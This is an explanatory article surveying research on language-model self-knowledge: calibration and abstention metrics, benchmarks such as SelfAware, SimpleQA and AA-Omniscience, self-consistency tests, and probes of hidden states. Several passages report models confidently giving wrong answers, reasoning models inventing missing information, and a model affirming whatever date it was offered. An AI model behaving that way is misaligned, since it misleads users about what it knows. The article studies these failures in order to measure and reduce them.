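# Can a language model learn the limits of its own knowledge from self-generated data?

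## What does it mean for a model to know the limits of its knowledge?

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing text, and developers train it on a very large body of writing. When people ask it a question whose answer it never learned, it often gives a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Researchers would like to train this ability. A cheap way to get the training data is to have the model write questions, answer them and judge its own answers, but it is not obvious that this can work.

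### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a small-town bridge opened in 1928, and someone asks a model for the year ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Six replies give 1931, three give 1928 and one gives 1934. Real models behave much like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

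The variation comes from the way such a model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z(token) / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The next token is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token has a piece as long as its probability. The token is added to the text and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead, so for the bridge it would return 1931 every time.

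Suppose each year is a single token, and the three years have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The chance that ten replies all give 1931 rises from about 0.6% at T = 1 to about 9% at T = 0.5, although the model has learned nothing. Agreement among samples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. The probabilities also reflect patterns in the training text, so a high probability, as Aboulalaâ puts it, "means typical, not correct".

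### Three ways of not knowing

People say "the model doesn't know" in situations that have little in common. Sometimes nobody could answer the question. Yin, Sun and colleagues gathered 1,032 such questions from sites such as Quora for a test set named SelfAware, described in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They examined a hundred by hand and found five groups: questions without a scientific consensus (whether humans are alone in the universe), questions about the future (the fastest transport in 2050), questions of taste, philosophical questions, and arithmetic problems with too many variables (how long John's 24 dollars will last if he spends "3 or 5" a week).

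A task can also exceed a model's abilities. A text-only model cannot produce a video, however much it has read about film. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains models on their own judgements of which tasks they can do, and filters out tasks that mention images or video. The models' judgements on such tasks agree easily, and the models already recognise the limits of a text-only system fairly well without extra training.

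Then there are missing facts, which people or other models know and this model doesn't. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines these as facts that humans know but for which no wording of the question raises the model's probability of the answer above a chosen threshold. If only some wordings succeed, the survey counts the fact as known but sensitive to the prompt. Such gaps are to be expected. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in a simplified setting. It shows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

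Recognizing missing facts is the hard part, and the prospects of self-generated data depend mainly on it. A model could learn to recognize that a question about transport in 2050 is unanswerable without any knowledge of transport, but the wording of a question about someone's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date. Which facts are missing also differs from model to model and may change when a developer retrains one, so no fixed list of unanswerable questions can teach a model which facts it lacks.

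A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers correctly and reliably from the rest. Where the boundary lies depends partly on the rule researchers choose for counting a question as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024) samples ten responses and by default counts a question as known only if all ten are right. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) draws eight samples at temperature 0.7 and calls a fact known if at least 75% are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown below that. A fact that a model gets right four times in five would usually count as known under the second rule but not the first.

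### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Researchers usually judge whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones by looking at its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each answer. The number can come from token probabilities, agreement among samples, or the reply itself when the prompt asks for a percentage. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of models in 16 African languages and English, separates calibration, discrimination and the usefulness of confidence for abstaining, and points out that any one can fail without the others failing.

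Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of the answers that carry 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and takes, in each bin b, the gap between the share of correct answers, acc(b), and the mean confidence, conf(b). The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, n(b):

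ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe it as the share of bets one would win by picking the higher-confidence answer in each pair as the right one, where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

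A model that answers ten questions, gets seven right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of exactly 0, because all ten answers land in one bin where accuracy and confidence both equal 0.7. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. All 21 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find the three errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training a model with a reward for calibration. The model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because it mostly changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values.

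Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers, with 90% confidence in the seven right ones and 80% in the three wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1. If the two confidence levels fall in separate bins, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is very poor. If they fall in the same bin, the ECE drops to 0.17, which is a good reason not to rely on ECE alone. The Brier score is 0.20, almost the same as before, because it combines the two properties.

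The second model's fault is much easier to repair. Someone with correct answers from outside the model can adjust its confidence scores, moving 90% up and 80% far down without changing the order of the answers. This kind of adjustment doesn't help the model that always reports 70%. Grimbly found the same limit in practice. Recalibration that kept the ranking lowered the ECE in African languages but did not raise the share of questions a model could answer at its English error rate.

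AUROC also needs careful interpretation. A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is and ignores the answer. It reaches an AUROC of 0.83 with a perfect ECE. Such a score is useless for choosing between several answers to one question, but it is close to what self-knowledge requires, since the aim there is to identify which questions the model can't answer correctly.

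Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Whether a model should abstain depends on how its answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues (2026) consider a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Ordinary accuracy sets t = 0, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. They found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use this scoring.

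When t is 0.75, the first model abstains on all ten questions because its 70% confidence is below the bar, and it scores 7.5. The second model answers all ten because even its lowest confidence, 80%, is above the bar, and it scores 7. With a bar of 85%, the second model abstains on exactly its three errors and scores 9.25. No bar can separate the first model's errors from its correct answers, because its confidence is 70% on every question. Good abstention depends first on discrimination, and calibration makes it possible to set the bar without trial and error.

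### Knowing and being aware of it

Much of the literature uses a grid of four boxes, which Yin and colleagues call the Know-Unknow quadrant. It is cruder than a confidence scale. In the table, "recognises" means that the model's confidence or its refusals track what it can do. The word need not imply anything about inner experience.

| | The model recognises this | The model does not recognise this |
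|---|---|---|
| It can answer correctly | Known known: it answers, correctly | Unknown known: it declines a question it could have answered |
| It cannot answer correctly | Known unknown: it abstains | Unknown unknown: it gives a wrong answer |

The entries follow Cheng and colleagues, who sort questions into the boxes by the model's behaviour. Papers use these terms quite differently. The knowledge-boundary survey counts facts that a model gives only when the question is worded in certain ways as unknown knowns, and *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) uses "known unknowns" for questions that nobody can answer. For missing facts, a known unknown is a question that the particular model recognises it cannot answer.

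Training for self-knowledge tries to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns. A model that refused every question would have no unknown unknowns, but it would be useless, so one also has to watch the top row. Refusals are also imperfect evidence that a model recognizes its ignorance. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, hedged on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know when the question was in Arabic and 5.0% when it was in English. This gap seems more likely to come from different habits of phrasing than from the model detecting its ignorance ten times as often in Arabic.

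### What a model can generate for itself

"Self-generated data" can refer to four ingredients, and a method may take some from the model and others from outside:

- the questions;
- the answers to them;
- the labels, which are verdicts such as right or wrong, known or unknown;
- the rewards, which are the numbers that reinforcement learning uses to make some outputs more probable than others.

Cheng and colleagues have the model answer questions from TriviaQA, an existing trivia dataset, and produce labels by comparing its answers with the dataset's. In Kale and Dhami's method, the model invents tasks, judges eight times whether each is feasible, and receives a reward equal to the share of judgements that agree with the majority. The questions, labels and rewards all come from the model, although a small seed set of verified examples starts the process. Both methods train a model on its own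 output, but only Cheng and colleagues check that output against an answer key throughout.

That difference matters most for labels and rewards. A model that graded its ten answers about the bridge by majority vote would mark 1931 as right and 1928, the true year, as wrong. The split vote is at least a sign of a possible error. In other cases, none of the sampled answers is correct. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", every reply was 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

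Using a second model to do the marking may help less than one would hope. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia. When they compared models from different families, the facts that both models lacked made up 75–91% of the facts that at least one of them lacked. The corresponding overlap for known facts was only 16–61%. Much of the overlap in missing facts arises because each model lacked 67–93% of the facts in either language, but a second model would still lack most of the facts that the first one lacks.

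A model can learn that it lacks a date without being given the date. But it needs some sign that the date is missing, and when it generates its own training data, the generator lacks the same facts as the learner.

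## How is self-knowledge tested, and how well do models do?

A test of self-knowledge has to separate what a particular model knows from what it doesn't, and few existing tests do. Early tests use questions that nobody can answer. Others use questions with missing information, questions about obscure facts, or tasks that the model makes up. A good score means something different on each, and on several a model can score fairly well by giving the same reply every time.

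### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin and colleagues started with 2,858 candidates for SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged them independently, and the researchers kept those that all three thought unanswerable. One example is whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea. The researchers then added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable set. A program compares each reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty. If any part of the reply is similar enough to one of them, the reply counts as calling the question unanswerable.

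*Knowledge of Knowledge* describes a larger set with much the same design, called Known-Unknown Questions. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 unanswerable questions and explained why each has no answer, and the researchers matched them with 3,447 answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions, such as which city would host the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't won the bid, have a false premise. Others, such as the exact weight of a watermelon, are too vague.

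Both tests report an F1 score for the unanswerable questions. Precision is the share of the model's "unanswerable" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every question unanswerable has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to s, the share of unanswerable questions in the set. Its F1 is therefore 2s / (1 + s). Half of the Known-Unknown Questions are unanswerable, so this model would score 0.67. On SelfAware, where the share is 31%, it would score 0.47.

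In results published in 2023, GPT-4 scored 0.75 on a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, and two human volunteers averaged 0.85. On Known-Unknown Questions, GPT-4 scored 0.76, only 0.09 more than the constant answer would. The base versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored between 0.51 and 0.56, lower than a model that never answers anything would score.

F1 also hides how different GPT-4 is from the constant answer. GPT-4 sorted about 75% of each kind of question correctly, while the constant answer gets all of one kind right and none of the other. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging two rates, accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable ones that a model declines, so no constant reply can score above 50. One method it compares scored 88.0 on the answerable half of Known-Unknown Questions and 13.5 on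 the unanswerable half, for an average of 50.7, barely above what a constant reply could score.

Even a score far above the baseline may reflect little self-knowledge. The unanswerable questions come from web forums and crowd workers, and the answerable ones mostly from trivia and reading-comprehension datasets, so a model could score well by learning to tell the two styles apart. The training experiments in *Knowledge of Knowledge* fit this explanation. Base models improved at the test after about 256 training examples and chat models after about 512. The gains carried over to SelfAware, where a 13-billion-parameter chat model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.74. Because the training examples were a fixed list, they can't have taught a model which facts it lacked.

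Another problem is that SelfAware labels a question answerable if people can answer it from Wikipedia, on the assumption that a model trained on Wikipedia can too. But GPT-4 answered only 43% of these questions correctly. A version of GPT-4 with perfect self-knowledge would decline every unanswerable question and also the 57% of answerable ones that it would get wrong. The test would count the latter refusals as mistakes, giving the model a precision of about 0.43 and an F1 of about 0.61, well below what the real GPT-4 scored. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their "Idk" dataset by labelling the questions separately for each model.

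### Questions with something missing

Real users seldom ask unanswerable questions such as what existed before the Big Bang. More often, they leave out information needed for an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. A good reply asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it.

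The team shortlisted 82 datasets on abstention and related topics and chose 20, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted these into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, subjective questions, missing context, and unclear intent. They created some of the items themselves, for instance by deleting everything before the final question in school mathematics problems and science questions, which removed the numbers needed to solve them.

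A small language model judges whether each reply counts as an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not to rank models with similar scores. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the team also checked precision and found that the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

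The tested models, from 2024 and early 2025, performed very unevenly. Recall was nearly perfect on a small set of questions with unknown answers, but close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset where the patient's description lacks key details. Unknown answers were the only scenario the models handled well, and the one that SelfAware tests. Making a model larger hardly helped, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

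AbstentionBench covers far more of the questions people ask than older datasets do, but most of it tests whether a model can spot a defect in the question, such as a request to calculate a dog's dose that doesn't give the dog's weight. The main exception is the scenario about outdated answers, where the right reply depends on when a model's training data ends. On one dataset of this kind, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have.

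### Does reasoning training make models worse at abstaining?

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train many of them by rewarding correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. When a question lacked information needed to answer it, they often invented that information and carried on.

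The likely cause is a reward that, like ordinary accuracy, gives no credit for abstaining. Evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each training stage. In most scenarios, training on example replies and then on human preferences raised abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, lowered it.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose with more tokens, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the "reasoning effort" setting in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

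Models' failure to abstain lies at least partly in what they have learned to reply. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the written reasoning often expressed uncertainty about a problem, but the final answer did not reflect it. They also found that a prompt listing the situations in which to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

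### Obscure facts and a price for guessing

Ackerman (2026) objects that a model's self-reports about its limits may simply echo its training text, and suggests borrowing a method from animal research, in which psychologists let an uncertain animal opt out of a trial. The equivalent for a language model is to ask it a hard question with a known answer and allow it to decline. Whether the model should answer or decline then depends on what it has learned.

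*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single short answer that shouldn't change over time. One person wrote the question and answer, a second answered it independently, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. After a further check of 1,000 questions, they estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty.

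A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline F-score is the harmonic mean of two rates: correct answers as a share of all questions, and correct answers as a share of those attempted. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

Suppose the model makes one more guess, with a chance q of being right. This adds 1 to A and, on average, q to C, so the score should rise whenever q is greater than C / (N + A), which is F / 2. For a model with an F-score of 0.40, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right should therefore raise the score. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out that the F-score encourages guessing. They suggest instead subtracting a fixed penalty λ for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which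 is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The scoring method matters a good deal in practice. The table shows percentages from the original 2024 results, and its last column applies a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
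| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o mini answered almost every question, mostly wrongly, while Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of them, yet their F-scores are nearly the same. GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but does clearly worse when wrong answers are penalized.

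The table's evidence about reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined far more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. These pairs may differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so the comparison is weaker than the one between s1.1 and its parent model. Still, a reasoning model can evidently learn to decline questions about facts.

SimpleQA has had several successors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers in the key and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on this version at the time, 55.6. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses questions on topics that interest many users and that Wikipedia can answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training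 data.

All three sets favour questions that existing models find hard. SimpleQA included a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong, and refusals didn't count as wrong. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Models probably make an unusually large share of confident mistakes on such sets. The sets are useful for comparing models, but error rates on them shouldn't be taken as error rates in everyday use.

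AA-Omniscience builds the penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a paper from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a declined, the index is

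Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

and the hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right, more than Claude's 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no real model came close to declining everything, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

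Scores have since risen sharply. On a 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. More reasoning doesn't seem to help at this level, since GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" effort setting and 43 at "xhigh".

It is less clear that the models have become better at recognising what they don't know. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the index still subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it must have answered about 24% wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus gives about 49%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 38 points higher on the index, with 31 points from more correct answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones, so most of the progress seems to be in knowledge. The comparison is rough, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*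 lists a revised version of the test, and a stronger model's remaining errors are on harder questions.

A hallucination rate of 73% doesn't prove poor self-knowledge either. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it has more than an even chance of being right. Of Claude Fable 5.1's answers that were graded right or wrong, about 74% were right. To judge its self-knowledge, we would need to know its chance of being right on each question. The hallucination rate can also make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. The lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines nearly everything.

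*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests self-knowledge more directly. The model answers a very hard question, usually a scientific one, then says yes or no when asked whether it knows how to solve it. It earns a point for saying yes after a correct answer or no after an incorrect one. The test uses an answer key and judges each model by its own performance, as a test of self-knowledge should. But a model that gets 20% of the questions right could score 80% by always saying no, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. On the benchmark's wider measures of self-awareness and metacognition, most of the 18 models, none newer than 2025, scored well below the human participants.

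### Tests that a model writes for itself

An answer key is expensive and limits the test to questions people thought to ask. Several researchers have therefore had the model write the test, then checked whether its responses are consistent with each other. Training on self-generated data is a similar process, so the weaknesses of these tests matter for training too.

*Can I understand what I create?* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version of the test. For example, a model is asked to write a paragraph of exactly 56 words, then to count the words in that paragraph in a fresh conversation. It fails if its count isn't 56. The team tested seven models on word counts, birthdays, mathematics, code and other tasks, with about 100 items for each. The score is the share of items on which the second answer matches the first. Most models did badly. GPT-4 averaged 31% over seven tasks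 and scored 3% on counting words. Its word-count score rose to 100% when the original request stayed in the conversation, perhaps because it could copy the number.

*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tests whether models are consistent about which tasks they can do. Each of five models invented 450 tasks that it could do and 450 that it couldn't, giving a reason for each infeasible task, such as missing context or too much computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's infeasible tasks included analysing how many dreams it takes to build a house out of tomorrow's memories. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and either attempted each one or declared it infeasible with a reason. A model agreed with itself if it attempted a task it had created as feasible, or if it rejected one it had created as infeasible and gave the same reason.

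The highest agreement was 80%, reached by GPT-4o with an elaborate prompt and by Mistral Large with a plain one. A model that attempted every task would get 50%, because half of the tasks are meant to be feasible. When GPT-4o contradicted itself about its functional abilities, it had always created the task as feasible and then declared it infeasible. Some of the agreement has little to do with self-knowledge. The infeasible tasks include malicious requests and offensive topics, which a model may refuse because of its safety training even though it could carry them out.

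Kale and Nadadur infer that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time, but this doesn't quite follow. When a model calls the same task feasible once and infeasible once, one of the two judgements must be wrong. If this happens on 20% of tasks, the average error rate across the two judgements is at least 10%. The true minimum is lower here because the 20% includes tasks that the model rejected both times for different reasons. Inconsistency doesn't set a corresponding maximum, because a model that makes the same mistake both times is still consistent.

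A model can agree with itself without being correct. When Tan and colleagues told models to assume they were experts in counting, the rate at which Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with itself rose from 0% to 63%. But when the researchers counted the words, none of its paragraphs had the requested length and none of its later counts was correct. The model had begun stating a word count in the text, as in "This paragraph, my friends, consists of precisely 58 words", and later repeated that number.

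Birthdays gave a similar result. Mistral-7B named a celebrity born on a given date and, when asked later, confirmed the date 92% of the time. It scored only 4% when the date was changed by a day, which should have changed its answer. The model seems to have been agreeing with almost any date it was given.

Changing the question is a sensible way to expose empty agreement, but the result can be hard to interpret without an answer key. In *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), a model writes science, technology, engineering and medical problems that it is confident of solving, then confirms that confidence in a second check. Software then replaces technical terms, translates the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changes the numbers by about 15%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each classified 79% of the altered problems as infeasible, compared with 58% for Mistral Large and 46%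 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorised solutions and mistaken this for the ability to reason, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The models may have been able to solve the altered problems but become too cautious. Or the alterations may have made some of the problems inconsistent, which can easily happen when every number in a physics exercise changes. The researchers spot-checked 10% of the samples and refined the procedure, but they scored only whether a model called a problem feasible, not whether it could solve the original or the altered version. Comparing the models' solutions with correct ones would help to tell these explanations apart.

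Kale and Dhami build their training method, KnowRL, on this same kind of self-agreement. If agreement rises after such training, the model's answers should be checked against an outside source before the rise is counted as a gain in self-knowledge.

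## Does a model carry an internal signal of its own ignorance?

A model can learn to recognise which facts it lacks only if something in its output or internal computations differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Researchers have found several such signals. A signal is present if an outside program can extract it from the model's computations. It is used if it changes what the model does, such as whether it declines to answer, and reportable if the model can state it when asked how sure it is. A signal can have one of these properties without the others, so detecting a model's errors from a signal doesn't prove that the model uses that signal.

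### Token probability and semantic entropy

The simplest signal is token probability, which the model computes anyway as it writes. In the bridge example, 1931 had a probability of 0.6. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes every long answer look doubtful, so researchers often average the logarithms over the answer's n tokens instead:

score = (1 / n) × Σ log P(token)

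This requires no answer key, and it works well when the possible answers are few and fixed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, found that a 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if it could see the options and reply with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The model could compare the listed options, but it was much worse at judging that all of them were wrong, which is closer to what self-knowledge requires.

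Later training can distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained on human feedback was badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. But token probabilities were the best calibrated measure of confidence in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), which compared methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Agreement among samples came second, followed by phrases such as "fairly sure", and percentages that the model stated were the worst.

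With free-form answers, a low probability may only mean that there are many ways to say the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. Their method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. In the simplest version, if a share p(c) of the answers falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

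SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Suppose the ten replies about the bridge are all worded differently, as in "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931". Counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the same as if the model had named ten different years. Grouping the replies by year gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.90. If all ten replies named 1931, the grouped entropy would be 0.

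Semantic entropy can also be computed without an answer key. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical perspective article, reports that it consistently detected errors better than token-level measures did. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a way to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It does not detect a wrong answer that a model gives every time.

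### Asking the model to judge itself

Kadavath and colleagues also had the model mark its own answers. After answering a question, the model rereads the question and its answer, then chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). Computing P(True) doesn't require an answer key, but without examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty marked examples helped, though marking them requires a key. The model was also worse at judging its own answers than those of smaller models.

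P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the model was first given five of its own sampled answers. In one example prompt, the proposed answer for the third US president is James Monroe, and two of the five samples are Thomas Jefferson. Some of the improvement may come from how often an answer appears among the samples, which is the information semantic entropy uses.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of whether it can answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers from the model to each TriviaQA question and graded them against the dataset's answer key. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. When trained only on trivia, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on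 writing Python functions and 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of filling in a passage's last word. Training on all four tasks raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.85, so the signal only partly carries over to new kinds of question.

P(IK) responds to more than the question's topic. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used questions alone. A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by naming numbers at random.

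### Reading the hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from it. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, which takes an answer key.

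Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, or probe, on the hidden states of models reading true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. It correctly classified an average of 71% to 83% of statements on a subject left out of training, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes failed on changes as basic as negating the statements, so the probes had presumably learned something other than truth.

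Probes can also predict whether a model's own answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximal confidence on almost every question, and that confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55. The entropy of its first-token probabilities reached 0.70, and probes ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the layer and token they read. This model, at least, contained information about its errors that its stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

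Since self-generated data comes without labels, a probe that needs none would be very useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their contrast-consistent search writes each yes-or-no question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". Exactly one version is true, so a truth probe should give them probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that add up to 1. After removing the average difference between "yes" and "no" texts, the method looks for a probe that minimises

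loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss enforces consistency, and the second discourages the trivial solution of setting both probabilities to 0.5. That solution gives a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

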